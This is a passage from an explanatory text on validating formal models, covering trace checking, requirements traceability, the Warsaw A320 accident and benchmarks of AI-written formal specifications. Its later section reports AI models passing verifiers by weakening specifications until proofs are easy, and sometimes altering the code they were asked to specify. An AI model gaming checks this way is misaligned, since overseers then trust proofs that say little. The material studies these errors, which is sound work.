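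*Trace validation* takes its examples from the system itself, checking whether a model permits the sequences of events that the running system has recorded. Engineers often use it with TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. For instance, *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies it to the audit logs of Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines.

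The false-timing error is a good target for this method. Suppose a second detector at the crossing records when each train arrives, and a tool compares the times with the model's 30-second minimum:

| Train | Seconds from sensor to crossing | Does the model permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping train | 48 | yes |
| Old express | 31 | yes |
| New express | 20 | no |

The third row contradicts the model, so the check finds the error even if nobody suspected the figure of 30. But the railway must first have recorded one of the new trains, because logs from before they entered service would all match the model. If one train in a hundred is new, a random sample of 50 trains has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none, and a sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance. Checking continuously is therefore safer than checking only when the model is new.

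You also can't tell from a mismatch alone which side is wrong. *OmniLink* (2026), a trace-validation tool, reports a failure whenever the system, its logging and the model are inconsistent, without assuming that any of them is correct. At the crossing, the mismatch might come from a detector clock that is ten seconds off. An engineer who knows that the railway has bought faster trains can quickly work out which side is wrong.

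Recordings would also expose the no-train error, since the model rejects the first train in the log. They would not expose the late-barrier or missing-requirement errors, because a crossing that works properly satisfies both G(train → down) and the weaker formula, and it raises its barrier whether or not a specification requires it.

### Replaying traces to grade AI-written specifications

SysMoBench, a benchmark for AI-written specifications, uses this comparison as its decisive test. Its harness splits recordings into steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each step, it puts the specification in the first state, applies the action and checks whether the result matches the recorded next state.

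Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, used 28 such steps from a spinlock, a mechanism that lets only one part of an operating system use a resource at a time. Four Claude models each wrote a specification. All four passed the checks for syntax, errors during exploration and three rules written by experts, but their scores on the recorded steps were very different:

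| Model | Correct, all 28 steps | Correct, 22 steps that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 19 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku's specification never left its initial state. It passed the expert rules because they were true in that one state, much as the crossing's safety property is true if no train ever comes. It also matched six recorded steps, all failed attempts to take a lock already in use, which leave the state unchanged.

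In Fable's specification, the lock stayed held after all 11 recorded releases. Dubray explains that the release works when the specification runs from its own initial state. It depends on an internal variable that the recordings don't contain, so the replay never set it. The failure therefore comes partly from how the test restores a state. With a simpler required format, all four models reached 100 per cent on the spinlock. A failed replay needs investigating before anyone concludes that the specification describes the wrong behaviour.

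A passed replay has a different weakness, because a model that permits everything accepts every recording. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that write TLA+ models of existing software and could pass replays by writing such a model. The system therefore also searches each model for forbidden states and tries to reproduce them in the real program. If the model can reach a forbidden state but the program cannot, this suggests that the model permits too much or that the rule forbidding the state is wrong. Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the code.

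The recordings must also come from the real world. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), Dubray examined his restaurant's payment software using traces recorded with an emulator of the card terminal and payment company. When the software accidentally requests the same payment twice, it looks for the existing payment's number in a particular field of the reply. The emulator's replies included that field, but a single test against the payment company's test server showed that real replies don't, so the software could never start its procedure for recovering the payment.

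The software and the emulator contained the same misreading, so comparing them could not reveal it. A railway would have the same problem if it tested the 30-second figure on a train simulator whose top speed came from the same old document.

### Unseen sequences and convincing pictures

An expert can look at only a few examples, however they are produced. If a model allows two events at every step, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, sequences of 20 steps. A model checker can search them all for a fault, but somebody has to define the fault first.

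In the Hybrid Level 3 model, a rule about the position of a train's rear end failed when the train's reported position was very uncertain. The team missed this error in the early animations because their model of the trains did not vary the reported length, which would have triggered it. They found it only when they connected the Hybrid Level 3 model to a train simulator that Thales was already using.

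The picture can also be wrong. If the glue file for the crossing draws a closed barrier as soon as the controller sends the command to lower it, the expert sees the road closed 25 seconds too early, and the drawing hides the interval in which an accident could happen. Someone therefore has to check the glue file too, although it plays no part in the proof.

A realistic picture may also make a model look more complete than it is. A photograph of an infusion pump shows every button, including any missing from the model, and a smooth animation of a train does not show that the model ignores ice on the rails. *Tool Support for Validation of Formal System Models* (Kamburjan and Stromberg, 2019) presents railway visualisation partly as a way for modellers to justify a model to a certification agency. That is a legitimate use, but a modeller who wants approval has little reason to choose the sequences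 most likely to expose problems. It is safer to let the expert run the model and try to cause a simulated accident.

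## Tracing requirements and assumptions into the formal text

When an expert sees a simulated train reach an open crossing, someone has to find out which requirement or assumption is at fault. To do so, they need to be able to trace each formula to the sentence it stands for, and each sentence to its formula. Engineers call keeping these links *traceability*. The links are easier to keep if the text separates the requirements for the railway, the assumptions about trains and barriers, and what the controller must do.

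### Requirements, domain knowledge and specifications

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, describe an influential way of making this separation. A *requirement*, R, is something the customer wants to be true in the world. *Domain knowledge*, W, is what is true of the world whatever the controller does. A *specification*, S, describes the controller's behaviour using only the signals it can receive and send. The three parts fit together if

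W, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that R follows from W and S combined. "Specification" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since the crossing's safety property, G(train → down), counts as a requirement.

Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the controller detects only coins and pushes on the barrier, not entries. It can lock or unlock the turnstile. Under the specification, the controller therefore locks the turnstile when the number of pushes equals the number of coins. This satisfies the requirement only because every entry needs its own push and nobody can push a locked barrier.

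The controller also has to lock the turnstile before the next push. Hydraulic damping ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry, and another 10 before the next push, so the controller has 760 milliseconds. If the damping wears out, a second visitor could enter without paying even though the controller obeys its specification.

Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification should let programmers build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. This makes their work easier, but they may then have no reason to question the domain knowledge. Someone who knows the domain, such as turnstiles or trains, has to check that knowledge.

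Jackson and Zave also keep facts and wishes in separate descriptions. "The barrier closes in 25 seconds" could be a measurement of the existing motor or an instruction to the supplier of a new one. An auditor can check the measurement with a stopwatch, but has to ask the railway whether the instruction is what it wants.

### Tying formal terms to the world

A verifier treats *train* and *down* as names without any meaning beyond the formulas that contain them. A *designation* connects such a name to something people can observe. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on Zave and Jackson's later work, defines it as "an informal description of the meaning of an atomic formal term". For the crossing, the designations might include:

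- *train*: some part of a rail vehicle is between the two edges of the road.
- *down*: the barrier arm is within one degree of horizontal.
- *sensor*: the first axle of a train passes the detector 1,000 metres up the line.

Suppose the last designation is wrong because the installed detector sends its signal only after the last axle has passed. When the signal is sent, the front of a 400-metre train travelling at 33 metres per second is 600 metres from the crossing and will arrive in 18 seconds, before the barrier has closed. Every formula is unchanged, and 30 seconds is still the correct travel time from the detector, but a signalling engineer could find the error by comparing the designation with the detector's manual.

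A term does not need a designation if engineers can define it using terms that already have one. For example, they can define *approaching* using *sensor* and *train*. Such a definition can be unhelpful, but observing the railway cannot prove it false, so auditors can limit their fieldwork to the designations and the domain knowledge.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), available in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996).

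The aircraft's software had to keep the pilots from using certain braking devices in flight. Since it could not observe directly whether the aircraft was on the runway, it relied on these conditions:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reverse thrust | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Ground spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift | Both shock absorbers are compressed, or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots |

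A shock absorber counted as compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The reasoning for reverse thrust can be reconstructed like this, with ↔ meaning "exactly when":

- W: both shock absorbers compressed ↔ aircraft on the runway
- S: reverse thrust available ↔ both shock absorbers compressed
- R: reverse thrust available ↔ aircraft on the runway

R follows from W and S, and the software did what S required, but W was false that day. The pilots were flying about 20 knots faster than normal because of reported wind shear, and they had banked the aircraft to the right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left one nine seconds and 755 metres later, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. Until the left gear touched down, neither the spoilers nor reverse thrust would work, and the crew could not override the conditions.

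The commission found that the left shock absorber stayed uncompressed because the aircraft's bank and remaining lift kept weight off the left landing gear. Popular accounts blame wheels that skidded on the water instead of turning. Water may have kept the wheels from reaching 72 knots, and it did make the brakes less effective later. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the design of the braking systems as a factor that affected the crew's actions.

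A designation for "on the runway" would have exposed the problem. If the phrase means that any main wheel is touching the ground, W is false in an ordinary crosswind landing. If it means that the aircraft's weight rests on both main gears, W is true, but R then allows nine seconds on the ground without reverse thrust. A pilot could have objected to either version without reading any code.

Such conditions are easy to confuse. For the wheel brakes, one passage of the University of Bielefeld transcription gives the condition as 80 per cent of a reference speed calculated by the braking computer, while another gives it as 72 knots. An engineer who copied only one passage into a formal model might get the condition wrong, and the link to the accident report would still look correct.

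### The 30-second assumption

The argument for a single train at the level crossing needs three pieces of domain knowledge:

- W₁: The sensor reports every train at the moment its first axle passes.
- W₂: The train reaches the crossing at least 30 seconds later.
- W₃: The barrier is fully closed at most 25 seconds after the controller sends the command, and stays closed until the controller raises it.

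Suppose the specification requires the controller to send the command within one second and not to raise the barrier until the train has left. The barrier is then closed within 1 + 25 = 26 seconds. The train takes at least 30 seconds to arrive, so the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing.

In the false-timing error, the new trains take only 20 seconds, so W₂ is false even though the proof is still valid. It would help to record that the 30 seconds came from dividing 1,000 metres by 33 metres per second, the top speed given in a particular list of trains. An engineer who later adds a train with a top speed of 50 metres per second to that list can then see that it invalidates the assumption.

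Writing out the derivation also exposes some missing assumptions. Without W₁, a train could arrive unreported and the proof would fail, so the engineers would have to add W₁. But a proof can succeed without an assumption that matters in practice, as happened with WPA2, whose models left out key installation.

### Keeping the links up to date

A simple traceability table for the crossing might look like this:

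| Sentence in the requirements document | Type | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing. | R | G(train → down) |
| Trains take at least 30 seconds from the sensor. | W | W₂ |
| The road reopens after the train has passed. | R | none |

An auditor who reads from left to right finds any sentence that has no formula, which is the missing-requirement error. Reading from right to left can reveal a formula with no corresponding sentence. Neither direction reveals a missing requirement for reopening the road if the document never mentions it.

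Stefan Hallerstede, Michael Jastram and Lukas Ladenberger developed a method and tool for linking such sentences to Event-B models, building on Jackson and Zave's scheme. The method lets some of the argument stay informal, which is useful when nobody can sensibly formalize a sentence. The tool can mark a link as suspect when the text at either end changes. A change to the list of trains could therefore prompt someone to review W₂, but only if the list is in the tool and linked to W₂.

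In aviation, traceability is part of certification. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, calls for links in both directions between the requirements given to the software team, the more detailed requirements derived from them, the code and the tests. If the team adds a requirement that can't be traced to a higher-level one, the team must send it to the people responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft.

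DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, adds two duties that are directly relevant to modelling errors. Developers must describe and justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis. They must also show that a formalized requirement is a conservative representation of the informal one, meaning that anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the original sentence. The late-barrier formula fails this test because it accepts a barrier that closes after the train has passed, but a reviewer still has to notice the failure.

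These duties would probably not have prevented the problem in Warsaw, because the software met the requirements it was given. DO-178C starts from those requirements, and separate guidance covers whether they are right for the aircraft.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its C code, publish a list of the proof's assumptions, including the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code and certain assembly code. Another assumption concerns devices, such as network cards, that can write to memory without going through the processor. An engineer who plans to add such a device can see from the list that the proof will not cover it unless something restricts its memory access or the engineer trusts it.

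People can use such a list to see where to look, but an assumption on it can still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Documents that combine prose and formal text

Links are less likely to become outdated if prose and formulas are in the same document. Isabelle/DOF, an extension of the proof assistant Isabelle, supports such documents. Writers label each passage as, for example, a requirement or an assumption, and Isabelle reports an error if a passage refers to a theorem that does not exist. Achim Brucker and Burkhart Wolff have used Isabelle/DOF with a railway software standard that has a category for safety conditions the system's user must meet. The 30-second minimum belongs in that category, since the railway decides which trains to run.

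Mathematicians who work in Lean often write a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical prose whose definitions and theorems link to their Lean versions. A coloured diagram shows how the results depend on each other and which ones people have formalized. Software can check that the linked Lean statement exists, and Lean can check its proof, but neither check compares the statement with the prose.

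A blueprint for the crossing could therefore link "the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing" to G(train → F down) and mark the result as finished. The link shows only that somebody meant the formula to represent the sentence. It saves the auditor from searching for the formula, but the auditor must still compare the meanings, perhaps using back-translation.

AI systems can now link requirements to formal clauses as they write them. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang, Su et al., 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which splits a plain-English description into small requirements and writes Lean clauses and tests for them. It records which clause and tests belong to each requirement, so if a test fails, it can repair the corresponding clause without rewriting the rest. With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen achieved 86.6 per cent on the specification-writing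 task of the VERINA benchmark, and across different models it beat other methods by up to 31.8 percentage points.

The record should also make an audit easier, because a person can compare one short sentence with one clause. But if an AI misreads a sentence when deriving a test, the test may agree with a clause based on the same misreading. The benchmark score measures the quality of the specifications, not whether the links help people find the remaining errors.

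### The gap between model and world

Some critics think there is a more fundamental difficulty than missing links. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith argues that proving the software correct would probably not have revealed the problem, because the designers' model did not account for the moon.

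Logic has a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but, as Smith points out, nobody has one of how the model relates to the world. A proof of "correctness" therefore shows only that two formal descriptions agree, so Smith would rather call it a proof of "relative consistency". Simulation can't show that the model matches the world either, because it runs only the model.

Smith's example of a bad specification requires a program to split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, it can return −1 and −14. Smith acknowledges that attempting a proof often reveals such mistakes, because it forces people to spell out their model.

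Smith's essay put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines. That part is out of date, because AI systems now prove properties of entire software libraries. But this progress concerns the relation between programs and models, so it does not answer his main objection.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) raises a similar objection to guaranteed-safe AI. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. Dickson expects proofs about AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

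Biology is Dickson's hardest case. He argues that predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A reader's comment published with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection holds for the machine itself, because a proof about a fixed list of sequences doesn't require a model of the human body. But if the requirement is that the machine never produces anything dangerous, W has to include the assumption that the list is complete. Biologists would have to judge that assumption, and it could become false whenever someone discovers or designs a new pathogen.

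*Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) defends verification against Smith and suggests writing uncertain behaviour as a condition, as in "if the operators follow their instructions, the system meets its requirement." Engineers can prove this statement rigorously even though they cannot prove that the operators will comply. This answers the claim that systems involving people are beyond rigorous proof, but Smith's worry about accidents remains, because they can happen when operators do not follow their instructions.

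### Replies from guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. In testing, for example, a self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but that result would no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got used to them. The testers may not have written down the assumption that other drivers' behavior would stay the same.

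This reply shows that the objection is not a reason to prefer testing, but a particular world model's assumptions may still be false, and experts might not spot the false ones.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, adds that a model does not have to be exact. It can give only a limit on a quantity, for example that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. As long as the limit holds, a proof based on it can be valid for the real system. At the crossing, engineers could assume that trains arrive after at least 15 seconds instead of 30. The new trains satisfy this assumption, but the existing design no longer passes verification because its barrier needs 25 seconds. The railway would have to move the sensor or buy a faster barrier. The more cautious assumption is less likely to be false, but it costs money, and someone still has to know that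 no train will arrive in less than 15 seconds.

### Monitoring assumptions at run time

The other main reply is to check the assumptions while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for self-driving cars, with monitors that would check whether the conditions in the world model still hold and, if not, switch to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

A proof of W, S ⊢ R guarantees R only while W is true, so it makes sense to monitor W. A reader who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The objection is fair against an unconditional guarantee, but this one is conditional, and advocates should say so when they present it to regulators or the public.

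A monitor also has to give enough warning. Suppose the crossing's sensor measures each train's speed and tells the driver to brake if the train will arrive too early. A new train travelling at 50 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs

50² / (2 × 1) = 1,250 metres

to stop. The sensor is only 1,000 metres from the crossing, so the monitor would detect the false assumption too late to stop that train. It would have to be farther up the line, with additional distance for the driver's reaction.

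*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that takes this into account. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier repeatedly checks that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety if it took over soon. At the crossing, a train would continue at full speed only while it could still stop in time or the barrier was already down. The proof covers a short period, but it needs its own assumptions about brakes and wet rails.

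A monitor can check only what its sensors measure. A speed sensor, for example, cannot detect a car stuck on the crossing. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations may detect the effects of an assumption that nobody wrote down, but only if those effects change something it records.

The Warsaw aircraft already checked at run time whether it was on the ground. Its sensors worked, but they measured the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels, which did not always show whether the aircraft had landed. The software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked when the readings did not meet its conditions. This is safe in the air, but on the runway it took away two means of stopping.

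## The errors AI makes in formal models and specifications

AI systems now write many of the formulas, assumptions and models that an auditor has to trace back to their sources. In 2026 benchmarks, the best model on each test got between 16 and 78 per cent of its specifications right. The range is wide mostly because the tests use different languages and different definitions of "right". The models tested were all older than the best ones available in December 2026, so current models probably make fewer errors, though the kinds of error may change more slowly.

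### How often the specifications are wrong

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well five AI models write specifications and proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were already old when the results were published. The models wrote 13,716 specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks. Verus accepted about half of the files, and 7,081 of these went through three further checks. The first looked for preconditions that no input can meet and postconditions that every output meets. The second tried the specification on right and wrong outputs, and the third used Verus to try to prove that it had the same meaning as a reference specification. Only 42.3 per cent of the 7,081 passed all three.

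Not all of the specifications that failed a check are wrong. For more than half of them, the only evidence of an error is that Verus could not prove that they match the reference, a proof that can fail even when the two mean the same thing. About 24 per cent of the accepted files have firmer evidence against them, usually a concrete case that the specification gets wrong.

The references also contain errors. Reviewers examined 61 suspicious ones and found probable defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. Eleven AI-written specifications from five models included this requirement and so failed the comparison. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the eleven matched it. An auditor who compares an AI's specification with an older, approved one should not assume the older one is right.

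A weak prover can distort the score even more. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on specifying 164 short Python problems in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant. A specification passed if an AI prover could show that it accepts every correct output in a large set of tests, and could not show that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28 per cent, but specifications written and reviewed by human experts for the same problems scored only 30.5 per cent. The experts are very unlikely to have got two thirds of such simple problems wrong, so in most of the failed cases the prover probably missed a proof that exists. The best model therefore came close to the experts on this test, and its score doesn't show that the other 72 per cent of its specifications were wrong.

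A TLA+ text describes both how a whole system behaves and what properties it should have, so it combines a model and a specification. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., July 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 write TLA+ from English descriptions of 100 systems. Opus did best, writing valid TLA+ for 87 systems, but only 16 of its texts passed the model checker. Across the three language models, 64 per cent of the failures came from names that did not match the checker's settings file. One specification for a clock, for example, used a constant called "Hrs", for which the file had no value. Such a mismatch stops the check from running, so nobody would mistake the result for a proof. When the researchers supplied the names, Opus's score rose to 26 per cent.

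Other texts passed the model checker without showing much. Of the 30 that passed across the three models, nine never left their initial state, much like the crossing model in which no train ever comes. Another nine checked only that variables had values of the right type. The model checker tests each property as the AI's own text defines it, so an AI can pass by defining the property badly. The pass rate for the same 300 outputs fell from 10 per cent to 1.7 per cent depending on how strictly Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues graded these passes.

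*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, June 2026) mainly shows how a test can go wrong. The 25 open models tested passed the model checker in 8.6 per cent of runs with one style of prompt and in none with three others. The zeros came from faults in the test set-up, such as conflicting directories, so they are not evidence of the models' ability.

The highest scores are from *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026), which gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and let them run Verus and correct their drafts. Each specification then had to pass an average of more than 200 hidden tests. Many of these were "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per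 cent.

These agents often wrote incorrect specifications for problems they could solve in code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. Its results also varied between attempts. It succeeded on about 57 per cent of the problems in each of three runs, but on only 35 per cent in all three.

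Figures for older models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote correct formulas for 49 of 112 aerospace requirements in one test. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it passed 7 of the 164 problems, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 46.

### The kinds of error

The table shows what each kind of error does if the rest of the specification is right:

| Error | Does a correct program pass? | Can a wrong program pass? |
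|---|---|---|
| Input condition omitted | perhaps not | no |
| Input condition too strict | yes | yes, if it fails only on excluded inputs |
| Postcondition too weak | yes | yes |
| Postcondition too strong | perhaps not | no |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both omitted an input condition when writing preconditions for a Codeforces problem. The input is *n* rectangles, at least *n* − 1 of which share a common point. Both models wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates of each rectangle but did not require the common point. A program that looks for this point is correct only if the point exists, so nobody could prove the program correct from these preconditions.

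An AI-written precondition (a condition on a function's inputs) can be too strict. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The AI's precondition allowed only characters between "A" and "z" in the standard character order, which excludes "+" and "~", although the function handles both correctly. The verifier accepted the specification because the function is correct for all the allowed characters. It would also have accepted a faulty program that turned "+" into "~".

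Another Codeforces problem asks for all the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that was too weak, requiring only that the two numbers are not both even. This condition is necessary, since two even numbers share the factor 2, but it isn't sufficient. It accepts (4, 5) and rejects (4, 6), so it can look correct after a few trials, but it also accepts (3, 6), although 3 divides both numbers.

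Wang, Jiang and colleagues give a simpler example, a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. The AI's postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to be in the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too strong for a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. It required the position of the result to be no later than the position of any longest string, which is impossible if the result appears in the list twice. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" is at positions 0 and 1, and the specification therefore requires 1 ≤ 0. No output can satisfy this, so even a correct program would fail verification.

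*Misplaced timing.* Benchmarks of single functions cannot contain an error like the late barrier, because a function takes its input, returns a result and stops. TLA+ texts can contain timing errors, but most of the failures in *TLA+-Bench* happened before the checker reached any timing property. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues mention one timing error that no syntax check can find, a missing *fairness condition*. At the level crossing, this condition would state that the barrier motor does not stall forever once it has started. Without it, the model allows the motor to stall forever, so the verifier cannot prove that the barrier ever closes. We can therefore learn little from the published error rates about how often current models write "eventually" where a requirement sets a deadline, although such deadlines are common in physical systems.

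### Why passing the verifier can reward a weaker specification

Suppose a verifier has proved that a program meets precondition P and postcondition Q. The program then also meets any P′ and Q′ for which

P′ → P and Q → Q′

always hold. In other words, a proof still goes through if someone narrows the inputs or promises less about the output. In the extreme case, P′ is *false* or Q′ is *true*, and every program passes.

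An AI that developers train on the verifier's results, or that revises its text until the verifier accepts it, can succeed either by finding a proof of a good specification or by weakening the specification until the proof is easy. Weakening it requires no intention to cheat, because a model that deletes each clause the verifier rejects will end up with the clauses that were easiest to prove.

Tools that don't use AI can also produce specifications that pass verification but specify little. Houdini, an older tool for Java, generates candidate clauses from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. On a set of 120 Java methods, 94 per cent of its specifications passed, compared with 68 per cent for the best approach based on a language model. But its clauses tend to be simple. Across this set and a larger one, about one in six of the Houdini specifications that passed had no postcondition.

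Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that had passed verification, nearly all of them written by six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition. With two of the AI methods, which allowed up to ten rounds of revision, about a third of the verified specifications lacked one, compared with only 2.6 per cent for another set of prompts with at most three rounds. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the extra rounds may not be the cause. In 5.6 per cent of all cases, the AI had changed the code it was supposed to describe, for example by altering the body of a method, so even a valid proof would apply to a different program.

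Other evidence suggests that completely empty specifications are easy to avoid. In *VerusEval*, only about 1.5 per cent of accepted files had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that was always true. Acceptance was also a useful sign of quality, since Verus could prove 47 per cent of accepted specifications equivalent to their references, but only 15 per cent of those whose proofs had failed. When accepted specifications seemed to be only stronger or only weaker than their references, they were more often stronger. The pressure to weaken a specification is real, but it doesn't explain most of the differences in that study.

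### Specifications that copy faulty code

Engineers often want a specification for code that already exists. An AI that sees the code may describe what it does rather than what it should do. If the code is wrong, the specification then contains the same error, and the code can be proved correct against it.

A simple case shows how this works. A contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells. The first has one cell, and each later one adds every cell that touches a side of the one before, so the sizes are 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns

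2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1

When GPT-5.5 saw only this code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the proof was immediate. If the programmer had typed + instead of −, copying the formula would have produced a wrong postcondition that matched the wrong program. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem statement, it built the specification from the rule for growing the diamond. That specification is an independent check on the code, but the verifier could not complete the proof.

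The example comes from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write a formal specification for each of 903 faulty C programs by human contestants. They gave the models each program and its requirement, but didn't say that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't meet the requirement. Each model produced a specification that the researchers classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs.

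Across the three models, 185 specifications, about 7 per cent of the attempts, let a faulty program pass. Of these, 111 reproduced the code's mistake and the other 74 were too weak to exclude it. Far more attempts failed because the specification had syntax errors or was wrong in some other way, but the 7 per cent matter most to an auditor because a successful proof hides the fault.

The quarter may be an underestimate. Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, which probably lowered their scores. They also sorted the specifications automatically by running them on up to 40 test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. It could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. Many of these were complex, and some may have been right.

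Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before seeing the program, but this helped very little. GPT-5.5 went from 235 faithful specifications to 256, while the other two models did slightly worse. Rounds of feedback from the verifier and an AI judge then helped the two weaker models considerably, but GPT-5.5 fell back to 251. When a proof fails, the model has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong, and changing the specification can bring it closer to the faulty code.

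In the level crossing example, an AI that sees a controller with no instruction to raise the barrier might write the requirement "once the barrier is down, it stays down". This is worse than the missing-requirement error because the specification now requires the fault, so a controller that reopened the road would fail verification.

### AI-written world models

There is no program to check a world model against, so researchers usually test whether it predicts events correctly or supports plans that work. Much of the early work used planning domains, which list actions along with their conditions and effects, as the ProB model of the crossing does. An AI that omits a condition may produce a plan that no real robot can carry out, such as picking up a cup with a hand that is already full.

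In 2023, Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write planning models for more than 40 actions, including household tasks. A syntax checker caught some of the errors, but it could not detect a missing requirement, such as a robot needing a free hand. People found other errors and explained them in plain English, and GPT-4 corrected them. With the corrected models, a planner solved 48 tasks. In 2025, Mengkang Hu and colleagues tested newer language models on a larger collection of planning domains. Those trained to reason did best, but even they had limited success.

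WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, learns from experience instead of from a description. An agent acts in a simple game or simulated household and records what happens. A language model writes a Python program to predict the results, and revises it whenever a prediction is wrong. The program must also imply that the agent can reach its goal. If this is wrong, the agent finds out by trying and corrects the program. No person has to review the program, but this works only where mistakes are harmless. At a railway crossing, for example, testing a wrong assumption about train speed by leaving the barrier open could cause a collision.

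Work from 2025 extended the idea to harder games. Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues combined many small programs, each predicting one aspect of a video game, and learned them from short demonstrations. Each program is easy to read, but the prediction depends on how the system weighs them all against each other. Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the written rules of games and records of play into Python models. A search program using these models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing moves directly, in nine of ten games. Because a game's rules are complete and public, an error in the model shows up as an illegal move or a wrong score. Errors are harder to detect in a model of a power grid or a hospital, where the rules are rarely so complete.

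For models of existing software, the code can serve as the standard, as it did for Specula's AI-written TLA+ models. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues report that an earlier version of Specula needed about an hour and a half of manual work to produce a model of Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. That is far less than writing such a model by hand would take, but the work still required someone who could tell which parts needed correcting.

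An AI that learned its model of the level crossing from old recordings would probably avoid the no-train error, since trains appear in every recording, but it would learn the outdated 30-second minimum. An AI that worked from the old requirements document would copy the same figure, so comparing the two models would not reveal the error.

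## Whether human reviewers catch misformalizations

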